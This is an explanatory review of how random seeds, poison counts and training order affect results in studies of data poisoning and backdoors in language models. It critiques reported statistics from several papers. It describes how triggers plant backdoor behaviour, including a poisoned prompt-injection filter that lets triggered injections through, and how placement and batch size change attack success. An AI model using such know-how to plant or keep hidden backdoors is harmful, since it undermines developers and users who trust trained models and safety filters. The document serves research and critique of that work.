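# Seed variance and statistical reporting in language-model poisoning studies

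## How a poisoning experiment works and where chance enters

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights slightly with each batch of examples until the model predicts its training text well. Much of that text comes from the public web, from contractors or from datasets that anyone can upload. An outsider who gets a few harmful examples into the training data can therefore change what the finished model does without access to the developer's computers.

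Most published attacks plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word or phrase, chosen by the attacker. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers study these attacks by adding poisoned examples to clean training data, training a model on the mixture as a developer would, and testing it with and without the trigger. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) added examples that paired the phrase "James Bond" with positive labels. They then inserted the phrase into negative sentences from thirteen tasks absent from the training data and counted how often the model classified them as positive. For comparison, they tested an unpoisoned model on the same sentences.

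Some attacks need no trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models to insert a particular year, animal, place or name into their responses to one kind of writing task, so the task itself activates the behaviour.

The word "poisoning" also covers attacks in which the attacker trains the model and then hands it over. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this "model poisoning" and reserve "data poisoning" for changes to the training data alone. An attacker who controls training could reduce the role of chance by repeating the training until a run comes out well, but a data poisoner has to accept the result of whatever run the developer does.

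### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a very large general corpus, and the poisoned examples are whole documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on corpora containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with a trigger followed by gibberish. In instruction tuning, which comes later, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with suitable answers, and the attacker contributes pairs of the same form.

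Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better one. An attacker can rewrite the preferred response or swap the labels, and *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested both. It mainly used direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on these comparisons and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. A model can learn to rank the attacker's response higher and still seldom produce it. In one experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the share of cases in which a model gave the attacker's preferred response the higher probability rose from 1.3% to 99.6%, yet attack success on new prompts stayed limited. The paper suggests the relative form of the training objective as one possible reason.

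In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model to score responses as human raters would, then adjusts the chat model towards responses that score highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who marks harmful responses as better whenever a trigger is present. Mislabelling 0.5% of the data corrupted the reward model, but the chat model reliably picked up the behaviour only at around 5%. Because the reward model scores responses that the chat model generates during training, random sampling affects training as well as testing, whereas in the other methods it affects only testing.

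### Counting the poison and scoring the attack

Poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data. Poison share, which many papers call the poison rate, is that number as a fraction of all training examples. Ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones give a count of 10 and a share of 10/1,010, or about 1%. Among 100,000 clean examples, the same ten give a share of 10/100,010, or about 0.01%. If success depends on share, the second attack should be far weaker. If it depends on count, as Souly and colleagues argue, the two attacks should perform about equally.

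The share also depends on whether it is measured in examples or in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Sun and colleagues used the first of these mixtures and describe it as a 1% budget, but in a typical configuration their ten poisoned examples made up 1.8% of the training tokens because the poisoned answers were long. For the 13-billion-weight model of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

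Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts, normally containing the trigger, on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If 240 of 300 such prompts produce it, the ASR is 80%. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should. Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger on which the model behaves normally. ASR means little without the other two measures, because a model that misbehaves on every prompt has an ASR of 100% but no backdoor.

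Studies define attack success differently. For attacks that make a model mention some brand or politician, Fu and colleagues measure how often the poisoned model does so when the trigger is present, then subtract how often a clean model that they trained the same way does. This removes mentions that would have occurred anyway, but it also means that chance in both training runs affects the score. In their gibberish experiments, Souly and colleagues report the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is, rather than a rate. They treat a rise above 50 as a successful attack.

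### One experiment, step by step

The fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues includes most of the steps where chance can enter a poisoning experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a publicly released chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. Different versions of the experiment used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

For each experiment, one study sampled its poisoned examples at random from a pool of harmful questions, each with a refusal and a compliant answer. Two draws of equal size can differ in topic, wording and length, and these differences average out less in smaller draws. In PoisonForge, the ten examples that taught a model to insert a year contained only seven distinct years; another ten would have contained others. Sun and colleagues attribute their least stable results to the random choice of poisoned examples.

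Clean examples are also sampled. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included a harmful question without the trigger, answered with a refusal, so that the model would learn to tell the two cases apart. They mixed both kinds with harmless instructions. When researchers fix the total size of the dataset and return unused candidates to it in clean form, drawing new poisoned examples also changes the clean data.

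In the main version of the experiment, a random shuffle also decided where the poisoned examples fell in the training order. The model trained on the data once, in batches of 32, with one adjustment of the weights per batch. At that batch size, the small mixture of 1,010 examples would give 32 adjustments, of which at most ten would involve any poison. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one, so training on the same examples in another order leads to a different model.

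How much initial weights matter depends heavily on the training stage. Pretraining from scratch starts every weight at a random value. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, which are the same for every run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But many fine-tuning recipes leave those weights unchanged and train small added matrices, called adapters. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In standard LoRA, one matrix of each added pair starts at zero and the other at random values, so two runs differ from the start even though the underlying model is identical. Reward models have the same issue on a smaller scale. Rando and Tramèr built theirs by adding a new output layer, which had no earlier training, to an existing language model.

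Dropout switches off a random selection of internal values at each training step, to discourage the model from relying on any one of them. PoisonForge applies it to the adapters at a rate of 1%. Setting dropout to zero removes this source of chance. Hardware is another source, and it is harder to control. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel and round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs. Two runs with the same data, data order and settings can therefore diverge, at first in the last decimal places, unless the developer forces the software to use a fixed order of operations.

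The weights are now final, but the measured ASR still depends somewhat on which test prompts the researchers choose. Souly and colleagues split their original questions into a training group and a test group before expanding them, while Rando and Tramèr drew 224 prompts at random from a larger test set.

To answer a prompt, a language model produces a probability for each possible next token, and the tester either takes the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens, and a temperature of zero is equivalent to greedy decoding. Wan and colleagues used greedy decoding in their experiments on arbitrary tasks. Souly and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 in their gibberish experiments, and Sun and colleagues sampled at 0.7, so in both cases the same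 model could pass a prompt once and fail it the next time.

Finally, researchers must classify each answer by whether it shows the planted behaviour. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. A model judge can add randomness if it samples its verdicts, and a different judge may classify the same answers differently. Many judging errors are systematic, so repeating the test does not average them out as it does random errors. For example, PoisonForge searches for exact words, so it never counts "Guatemalan" as a hit for "Guatemala".

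### What "three seeds" can mean

A program generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a given number, called the seed. Running the same program with the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. Researchers report seeds so that others can repeat a run, and vary them to see how much a result depends on chance. But readers cannot tell from the seed alone which of the random choices described above depend on it. One seed may control the shuffle, the adapter weights and the dropout, while a separate script draws the poisoned examples with another seed or with none.

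*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) uses seeds 0, 1 and 2 to select three different sets of poisoned examples from a pool of 5,200, and its error bars show the standard deviation over the three resulting runs. In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues did three complete training runs with different seeds for each of 24 configurations, producing 72 models. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says the runs were repeated "to account for the inherent noise in training runs". The phrase "different random seeds" in the paper's methods section could mean new starting weights, a new order of documents, or both.

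The error bars in PoisonForge's main results come from three rounds of response sampling on the same trained model, so they don't measure the spread between training runs. In a much more demanding test, reported in an appendix, the authors redrew the data under seeds 1, 21 and 42 and retrained three of their twelve models. For a few configurations, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of more than ten percentage points across these seeds.

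### One model and its configuration

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separated repeated testing of one model from repeated training. They studied fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data rather than poisoning, because such fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse unsafe requests. They first gave one model the same 440 unsafe requests five times at temperature 0.7. The weights were fixed, so the results varied only because of response sampling. They then trained five models on the same data with the same settings but different seeds, and tested each. They attribute the spread among those five at temperature zero to the training seed. At 0.7, randomness from both training and response sampling contributes. In their most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled was 0.73 or 0.82,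 depending on the seed.

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from measuring a trained model with a limited number of prompts and responses. Using more prompts, and more responses per prompt, reduces it. Neither shows how well that one model represents its configuration (the fixed choice of model, data recipe, poison count and training settings), because models trained with the same configuration vary from run to run. To measure this variation, researchers need a new training run for each replicate, the unit that they must repeat independently. If the claim is that any ten poisoned examples of a certain kind are enough, each new run also needs a new draw of poison.

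## How much the same attack differs between training runs

Besides training a model to treat "James Bond" as praise, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model fail at any task whose input mentioned him. They fine-tuned models on 756 tasks and tested them on 119 others. In the more damaging of their two methods, the poisoned examples taught the model to answer with the trigger phrase. They measured success by how far the model's average score fell when they inserted the trigger into the test inputs. An unpoisoned model's score also fell, by 8.1 points, because changing a name in a text can make the reference answer wrong.

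One experiment kept the poison count at 756 and varied how many training tasks contained the poison. With 36 poisoned tasks, the fall ranged from 42.9 to 46.0 points across training runs. With 18, it ranged from 8.0 to 43.5. The 8.0-point fall is no larger than the trigger causes in an unpoisoned model, so the attack failed completely in at least one 18-task run, while in another the fall was within the 36-task range. The paper doesn't report how many runs produced these ranges, so complete failure may have been common or may have happened only once.

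Wan and colleagues conclude that spreading the poison over more tasks makes the attack more consistent. This is plausible, because they picked the poisoned tasks at random and a small sample is more likely to be an unlucky one. But the range at 36 tasks may also be narrow because the runs all ended near the largest possible drop, which left little room for them to differ. A poisoned model scored about 47 without the trigger, so it could hardly fall by more than 46 points.

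Their attack on sentiment also gave uneven results. They retrained the model at each of several poison counts between 20 and 400, and success generally rose with the count, but the 11-billion-parameter model's result at 200 examples did not fit the trend. They then ran the 3-billion-parameter version three times, with new poisoned examples and new seeds, and average success rose almost steadily. These repeats show that chance can produce such unevenness, but not that it produced the odd 11-billion result, because the averaged runs used the smaller model.

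The repeated runs in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* mainly vary which poisoned examples are used. The test set had about 15,000 instructions and the models used greedy decoding, so sampling error should be very small and the error bars should mostly reflect differences between runs. The paper shows the error bars only in a graph, without printed values. The draws also overlap more as the poison share grows, because they all come from the same pool of 5,200 examples. At a share of 1%, each seed picks 520 examples, and two draws have about a tenth of their examples in common. At 5%, they have half in common. At 10%, the attack uses the whole pool, so all three seeds pick the same examples, and any remaining spread must come from something else, such as the training order. Narrower error bars at high shares would therefore be weak evidence that the attack had become more reliable.

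### Three data seeds in PoisonForge

Sun and colleagues built PoisonForge to compare many versions of one attack. In "fixed" mode, all ten poisoned examples contained the same planted entity (a year, animal, location or name), such as "Guatemala". In "category" mode, the entity could be any member of a class, such as the countries of Central America. The entity appeared either once or five times per response. With four kinds of entity, two modes and two numbers of mentions, there were 16 configurations per model. The tests used 500 new prompts from the target task. Most of the published results come from a single data seed.

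To check stability, they repeated all 16 configurations under three data seeds on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The main text reports that the configurations kept their ranking and that standard deviations across seeds stayed below 7 percentage points. But the appendix lists success rates of 63.7 ± 16.2% for Gemma-2-9B with a fixed name, 61.3 ± 13.0% for Gemma-2-9B with a fixed year, and 57.0 ± 16.0% for Qwen-2-7B with a location from a category.

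The smaller figure matches an appendix table in which every entry averages the four kinds of entity, with standard deviations from 0.8 to 5.6 points. For Gemma-2-9B with a fixed entity mentioned five times, the table gives 56.8 ± 0.8%, even though that average includes the unstable name and year configurations. Averaging the four standard deviations would give (16.2 + 13.0)/4 = 7.3 points even if the other two were zero. Sun and colleagues must therefore have averaged the four success rates within each seed, then calculated the standard deviation of that average across seeds. A seed's above-average results for one entity offset its below-average results for another.

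Some of that cancellation was luck, because if the four configurations had varied independently, the name and year results alone would have given the average of all four a standard deviation of about 5 points. In any case, an attacker who wants a model to mention Michael Jackson depends on one configuration, and the average of four is a poor guide to how reliable that one is.

The appendix also gives a median "standard error" of 5.1 points across the 48 configurations, and a mean of 5.6. The standard error of a three-run average is the standard deviation divided by √3, so if the label is correct, the typical standard deviation is about 9 points. The rest of the data suggest that these figures are actually standard deviations. Averaging four independent results of similar spread halves the standard deviation, so a mean of 5.6 would fall to about 2.8 in the averaged table. The twelve standard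 deviations in that table have a mean of 3.2. Even a typical spread of 5 or 6 points is much larger than the effect of decoding. When Sun and colleagues switched from sampled to greedy responses on the same three models, a configuration's success rate changed by 1.8 points on average.

Under every seed, five mentions beat one, and in category mode years were the easiest entity to plant and names the hardest. These gaps are large. For Gemma-2-9B with a fixed entity, success averaged 56.8% with five mentions and 22.4% with one. Finer comparisons are less reliable. The paper's headline result is that 11 of 12 models exceeded 70% success in their most vulnerable configuration, but one of the 11, Gemma-2-9B, scored 70.8% on a single seed. A different draw of ten examples could easily have put it below 70%.

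Chance may also explain a drop in the attack's success rate in a smaller experiment on another writing task. Doubling the number of poisoned examples from ten to twenty raised the success rate on Qwen-2-7B in seven of eight configurations but lowered it from 19.6% to 9.0% in the eighth. Sun and colleagues suggest that the particular poisoned examples drawn may be responsible.

### Why the spread is widest at middling success rates

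The preprint *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a finer series of repeated runs. Lelle trained adapters that turn a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a system's instructions. The poisoned examples taught the filter to let through injections that began with the trigger. In a first sweep with one seed, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with ten poisoned examples and 100% of the time with 25, which looks like a sudden threshold.

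Lelle then trained three adapters at every poison count from 15 to 24. Average success rose from 31% at 15 examples to 94% at 24, so the increase was more gradual than it had first appeared. It was also uneven, with averages of 79% at 21 examples, 69% at 22 and 92% at 23. One extra poisoned example is unlikely to account for the 23-point increase from 22 to 23 examples. The standard deviation across seeds was 21.7 points at 22 examples and only 2.4 at 23.

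Part of this pattern follows from the limits of a percentage, which cannot go below 0 or above 100. Statisticians often convert a rate p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no such limits. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, and 95% about 2.9. Suppose that chance in training moves a model's log-odds by a typical amount s, the standard deviation between runs on this scale. The slope of the log-odds curve at p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so converting a small shift back into a success rate gives

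change in p ≈ p(1 − p)s.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero at both ends. With s = 1, success varies by about 25 points around 50% but by only about 5 points around 95%. The exact conversion gives similar results, with a shift of 1 in log-odds taking 50% to 27% or 73%, and 95% to 87% or 98%. Success varies less when an attack already works on nearly every prompt because a lucky run has few prompts left to gain, and an unlucky run loses only the few on which the attack barely worked.

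Dividing a published standard deviation by p(1 − p) gives a rough estimate of s. The table lists these estimates for some of Lelle's poison counts and for the three unstable PoisonForge configurations.

| Configuration | Mean success (%) | Standard deviation over three seeds (points) | Estimated s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, 15 poisoned examples | 31.1 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Lelle, 19 poisoned examples | 56.1 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
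| Lelle, 22 poisoned examples | 68.9 | 21.7 | 1.0 |
| Lelle, 23 poisoned examples | 91.7 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Lelle, 24 poisoned examples | 93.9 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Sun and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B, fixed name | 63.7 | 16.2 | 0.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B, fixed year | 61.3 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen-2-7B, location from a category | 57.0 | 16.0 | 0.7 |

The spread in Lelle's results fell from 21.7 points with 22 poisoned examples to 6.4 points with 24, while the estimate of s hardly changed. Lelle takes the narrower spread from 23 examples upwards as a sign that the model learns the trigger whichever examples it sees. But the ceiling could cause much of that narrowing even if chance affected training as strongly as before.

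An average success rate near 50% allows a wide spread between seeds but doesn't guarantee one. With 19 poisoned examples, success averaged 56%, with a standard deviation of only 5.5 points. Smaller adapters trained with 25 poisoned examples averaged 53%, also with little variation between seeds. Standard deviations estimated from three runs are very rough, and Lelle tested each adapter on only 60 prompts containing the trigger, so some of the measured spread is sampling error.

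Lelle attributes the wide spread between 18 and 22 examples to the choice of poisoned examples. The experiment cannot establish this, because the seed that selected those examples also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. Separating these effects would require some runs that vary only the poisoned examples and others that keep them fixed while varying the other two factors.

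### Runs in which the backdoor takes or fails

When s is large, runs split into two groups, whereas the calculation so far has assumed that they scatter around one typical result. Suppose the log-odds follow a bell curve centred on zero, a success rate of 50%. Once s exceeds √2 (about 1.4), rates near 50% are no longer the most common, and results cluster towards 0% and 100%. With s = 3, a run one standard deviation above the centre succeeds 95% of the time and a run one standard deviation below it 5% of the time. Runs could also split because the model either learns the link between trigger and response during training or never does. A handful of runs is too few to distinguish the two explanations, but in both cases the backdoor worked in some models and failed in others.

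Lelle saw something like this on Llama 3.2 1B. With 25 poisoned examples, two adapters reached about 97% and 90% success, and the third reached 30%. The mean is 72%, which isn't close to any of the three results. The 18-task attack by Wan and colleagues may be another case, since its lowest result is close to no effect and its highest is close to the maximum. But we don't have the runs in between, and the results could equally be spread smoothly across that range.

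The clearest comparison of several attacks comes from image classifiers. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how easily defenders can detect backdoors, includes four attacks that each poisoned 5% of a standard image dataset, with five training seeds per attack. For three of them, the success rate varied by less than half a percentage point across seeds. For the fourth, WaNet, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, with two runs clearly weaker than the rest. Those two runs also scored lower on one measure of the trace that the backdoor leaves, at 5.5 and 6.6 compared with 8.9 to 9.6 in the others. This suggests that they had learned a weaker backdoor and were not just tested on harder images. Even the weakest run partly succeeded, so the runs do not divide cleanly into successes and failures.

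When a backdoor forms in some runs but not others, the mean mostly reflects how many runs it formed in. A mean of 70% could come from ten models that each misbehave on 70% of triggered prompts, or from seven that nearly always misbehave and three that almost never do. In the second case, the standard deviation would be close to 46 points, and a developer with one model would mainly need to know which group it belongs to. A rising dose-response curve is ambiguous in the same way, because extra poison might strengthen every backdoor or only increase the share of runs in which one forms. Each run's score and the share of runs above a stated threshold distinguish these cases.

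### Preference data and reinforcement learning

No published study appears to have repeated an attack on preference data over several seeds and reported the spread, though there are reasons to expect a large one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes the effect of preference labels on the final model as "less direct and harder to predict" than the effect of tampering with numerical rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also involves chance both when the developer trains the reward model and when the chat model learns from it. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for the second step, as brittle to its settings. However, this brittleness concerns deliberate changes to the settings, and an algorithm that is sensitive to its settings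 can still give similar results under different seeds.

If a study trains five chat models against one reward model, the spread among them reflects only variation from the second step, training the chat model. To capture variation from both steps, the study must repeat the whole process five times, training a new reward model each time. If the two steps contribute independently and their effects add, the variance across these full repetitions (the square of their standard deviation) is the sum of the variances from the two steps.

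Some newer methods have no learned reward model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores responses by fixed rules, so the attacker has no preference labels to corrupt. The model still learns from responses it samples during training, so sampling remains a source of random variation between runs.

Rando and Tramèr trained several reward models and several PPO chat models, but with a different trigger each time. Changing the trigger changes the attack, so the differences between these models reflect both the trigger and ordinary run-to-run variation.

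Pathmanathan and colleagues show that the choice of poisoned examples can matter a great deal in direct preference optimization. They poisoned 0.5% of a dataset of 42,537 preference pairs, or about 212 pairs, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the trained model's responses from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the rating was 2.26 when they chose the pairs at random and 3.42 when they chose those with the highest estimated influence on training. This comparison is little help in estimating how much one random draw differs from another. A random set of 212 would contain, on average, only one pair from the most influential 0.5%, so random draws would mostly resemble each other in this respect.

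In the same experiments, with randomly chosen pairs, GPT-4's rating fell from 3.43 to 2.93 when the poison share rose from 4% to 5%, while a second measure, based on scores from a reward model trained on clean data, rose from 3.02 to 4.26. Both measures come from the same two trained models, so run-to-run variation cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions. More training runs would show how stable each measure is, but not which one to trust.

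*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows poison through a longer sequence of training stages. At a poison share of 0.1%, a 4-billion-parameter model showed the planted behaviour in 0.2% of tests after pretraining, 22.5% after instruction tuning, 24.2% after direct preference optimization and 20.0% after GRPO. A test counted as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded. These figures come from a single seed. At a success rate of 22%, even s = 0.5 would mean a spread of about 9 points between runs, larger than any difference among the last three stages. The relevant spread could be smaller, because those stages were applied in turn to the same pretrained model. Repeating the preference and GRPO stages from the same instruction-tuned model would show whether GRPO weakens the backdoor.

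## Where and when the poisoned examples appear in training

The same poisoned examples can reach a model early or late in training. In some studies the researcher chooses their position, for example by putting them all at the start or all at the end. That choice is part of the configuration and applies to every run, so it can raise or lower the average attack success rate. In other studies the training program shuffles the data, so each run gets its own arrangement, which adds to the spread around the average. Shuffling changes only the positions of the poisoned examples, whereas Sun and colleagues redrew the examples themselves.

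A random shuffle almost never produces the arrangements that researchers choose, such as putting all the poisoned examples at the start of training or all at the end. If k poisoned examples land at random positions between 0 (the start of training) and 1 (the end), their average position has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√(12k), which is 0.09 for ten examples and 0.02 for 250. The chance that all ten fall in the second half of training is 1 in 1,024. On average, 1/(k + 1) of training comes after the last poisoned example, or 9% for ten examples and 0.4% for 250. Differences in placement between shuffles should therefore matter most in attacks with few poisoned examples. Comparing "all at the start" with "all at the end" shows how much placement can matter, but it gives little information about how much results differ between two ordinary shuffles.

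Two studies that use the same number of poisoned examples may get different success rates only because one placed them early in training and the other late. If either study does not report the placement, readers cannot separate this effect from differences in the model or the trigger. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English-French language models, does report this placement. The developers distributed the poison throughout the pretraining corpus, and each poisoned sample appeared once.

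Reporting when poisoned examples appear is not enough to isolate the effect of timing if something else changes with it. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) compares two schedules for models trained on protein sequences. The uniform schedule keeps the poison at 1% of the training blocks throughout, while the ramp schedule delivers half of its poison in the last 29% of training. But the uniform schedule contains 117,629 poisoned samples and the ramp schedule only 11,723, so any difference in attack success could come from timing or quantity.

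### Poison at the start, at the end or mixed throughout

Souly and colleagues tested three placements in their experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first, they shuffled the poison into the whole dataset. For the other two, they grouped the poisoned examples with the matching harmful questions and refusals in one block. They put this block either before or after the harmless instructions. They used datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples and highlighted the median of five runs at each setting.

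Mixing the poison throughout worked best. A block at the end was similarly effective if it contained about 100 or more poisoned examples and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, stayed constant. A block at the start mostly failed, because the harmless training that followed wore the backdoor away. After 100,000 clean examples, attack success had fallen to nearly zero regardless of the poison count. (The paper equates this with 32,000 updates, but at its stated batch size of 32 it would be about 3,100.)

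A model with a single weight shows why early examples fade. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, start the weight at 0 and train it on one harmful example, labelled Y = +1 or −1, among many safe examples labelled 0. Each update moves the weight a fraction η of the way towards the current label. The harmful example moves it to ηY, and each safe example after that multiplies it by 1 − η. After m safe examples, the weight is

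η(1 − η)^m Y.

With η = 0.01, 37% of the original effect remains after 100 later examples and 0.7% after 500. Rosati and colleagues also varied when a fixed block of training on a target task occurred during the training of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The later the block came, the faster the model tended to relearn the task.

Souly and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with a learning rate that fell steadily during training. The attack with the block at the end now failed too, which they attribute to the low rate by then. If the rate falls to zero, the last 200 of 10,000 examples (100 poisoned and 100 matching clean ones) train at an average of 1% of the starting rate. In a dataset of 1,000, a block of the same size at the end trains at 10%. Attacks with evenly mixed poison also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the number needed for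 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when they cut the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1.

The one-weight model reproduces this pattern if η also falls linearly from η₀ to zero over T updates. A harmful example with r updates remaining first moves the weight by η₀r/T, and the later updates multiply that effect by about exp(−η₀r²/2T). The remaining effect is largest at r = √(T/η₀). With T = 1,000 and η₀ = 0.01, the best position is about 316 updates before the end. An example at the very start has about 4% as much effect as one at the best position, and the last example has about 0.5%. Real models are far more complicated, but the calculation suggests that mixing works under both schedules because some of the poison always lands near the best position, wherever that is.

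Later clean training does not always erase a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) studies an attack designed to survive further training. When the target task was mathematics problems, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the later fine-tuning. Reversing the order of the later fine-tuning stages made no significant difference to its success on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. The paper concludes that the attack is "invariant" to task order, but it bases this strong claim on only two orders and one model.

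### The result with 20 examples

Souly and colleagues report that, with a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, which is the opposite of what the one-weight model predicts. They infer that harmless fine-tuning makes a backdoor harder to learn later but doesn't completely remove one the model has already learned. They call this path dependence, meaning the result depends on the order of training as well as its content, and say they have no good explanation for it.

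The paper describes this result inconsistently. Its plot captions describe poison at the start as "mostly ineffective" for both dataset sizes, under both the constant and the falling learning rate. Both descriptions could be true if 20 examples at the start left a weak backdoor and 20 at the end left almost none, but then "sufficient" is too strong. To save computing time, the researchers also tested fewer poison counts for the start and end placements, so the counts at which these attacks begin to work are only roughly known.

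Chance could also produce the contrast. Suppose 20 examples create a backdoor in half of all runs, wherever the block is placed, and have almost no effect in the other half. The median of five runs follows the majority, so each median is equally likely to show success or failure. Success at the start and failure at the end would then occur in one in four comparisons, even though placement made no difference. This explanation would not work if the five runs at each placement agreed closely.

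The two dataset sizes provide better evidence for path dependence. An attack at the end of training needed fewer poisoned examples after about 1,000 clean examples than after about 10,000. A direct test would train models on different amounts of clean data, then on the same block of 20 poisoned examples, and measure attack success immediately. Continuing the clean training would then show how fast the backdoor fades. The published experiment that put poisoned examples at the start measured success only after the clean training that followed, so it cannot separate learning from forgetting.

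Other work gives some reason to expect that the order of training data has a lasting effect. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages and found that its activations reflected the order of the stages, and still did after 30 more passes through all the data mixed together. This shows that models trained on the same data in different orders can remain different, but not that earlier clean training makes a backdoor harder to learn.

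### Density, frequency and starting point in pretraining

Souly and colleagues studied placement in pretraining without training large models from scratch. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B from a published checkpoint halfway through its pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They inserted a poisoned batch at every update, every second update or every fifth update, and poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in each of these batches.

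At a given density, models needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the poisoned batches were consecutive or had clean batches between them. At higher densities, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total but slightly fewer updates. One 1,024-example batch at 50% density contained as many poisoned examples as five at 10%, but was less effective at teaching the backdoor. Adding poisoned examples to a batch therefore helped the attack, but with diminishing returns.

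They also compared starting points, using copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 updates. They trained each copy on fully poisoned batches at the same low learning rate, with three seeds and 95% confidence intervals. All three copies reached high attack success after four batches, which suggests that the amount of earlier clean training made little difference. But four batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples, so this comparison could not show a difference of a few dozen examples, like the one reported for Llama.

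With the learning rate Pythia originally had at each point in training, the attack still needed roughly the same number of batches. Results were noisier for the earliest checkpoint, which had a higher learning rate. Poisoning earlier in training can therefore increase the spread between runs as well as change the average, though three seeds give only a rough idea of how much.

All of these runs began from clean copies, so they do not measure the effect of poison earlier in pretraining. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses training on contaminated data and finds that, by a late checkpoint, the accumulated poison has already moved the model away from its clean counterpart. A model poisoned throughout pretraining may therefore respond differently to the last batches than one that was clean until then.

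Souly and colleagues also continued clean training for at least 1,700 updates after the attack had reached nearly 100% success. The backdoor faded at different speeds in the three poison mixtures they compared, but they declined to say which features made it last, because they had only three data points. The attack's success rate fell faster with one mixture than with another at first, but was higher with that mixture after 3,000 updates, so the ranking of the mixtures would depend on when they measured.

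### Does the number of poisoned updates matter?

Souly and colleagues suggest that density matters because a model needs a certain number of "sequential gradient steps" on poison, meaning successive updates that include poisoned examples. These updates apparently don't have to be consecutive, since clean batches in between made little difference. The idea would also help explain why mixing worked best on Llama. A block of 20 poisoned examples and 20 matching clean ones spans only two batches of 32. The same 20 poisoned examples, shuffled into a dataset of 1,000, would fall in about 15. The idea cannot explain the reported difference between placing the block at the start and at the end, because both placements give the same number of updates.

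Newer results complicate the hypothesis. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers. The poisoned lists came from a model instructed to answer in German, and their prompts contained the name Michael. No training example contained German, but some of the trained models answered other questions from "Michael" in German. In one experiment, the researchers mixed 500 poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones, made ten passes through the data and varied the batch size. Batches of 16 would spread the poison over about 4,800 updates, compared with about 2,800 for batches of 256. Yet batches of 16 produced no German in any of three runs, while with batches of 256 the rate of German answers peaked at 24%, 2% and 24%. Batches of 32 and 64 also failed in every run.

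More poisoned updates did not help the attack here, perhaps because many clean updates separated them. With batches of 16, only about one update in 13 contained any poison. These examples also carry a much weaker signal than direct demonstrations of the planted behaviour, so direct attacks may respond differently to batch size.

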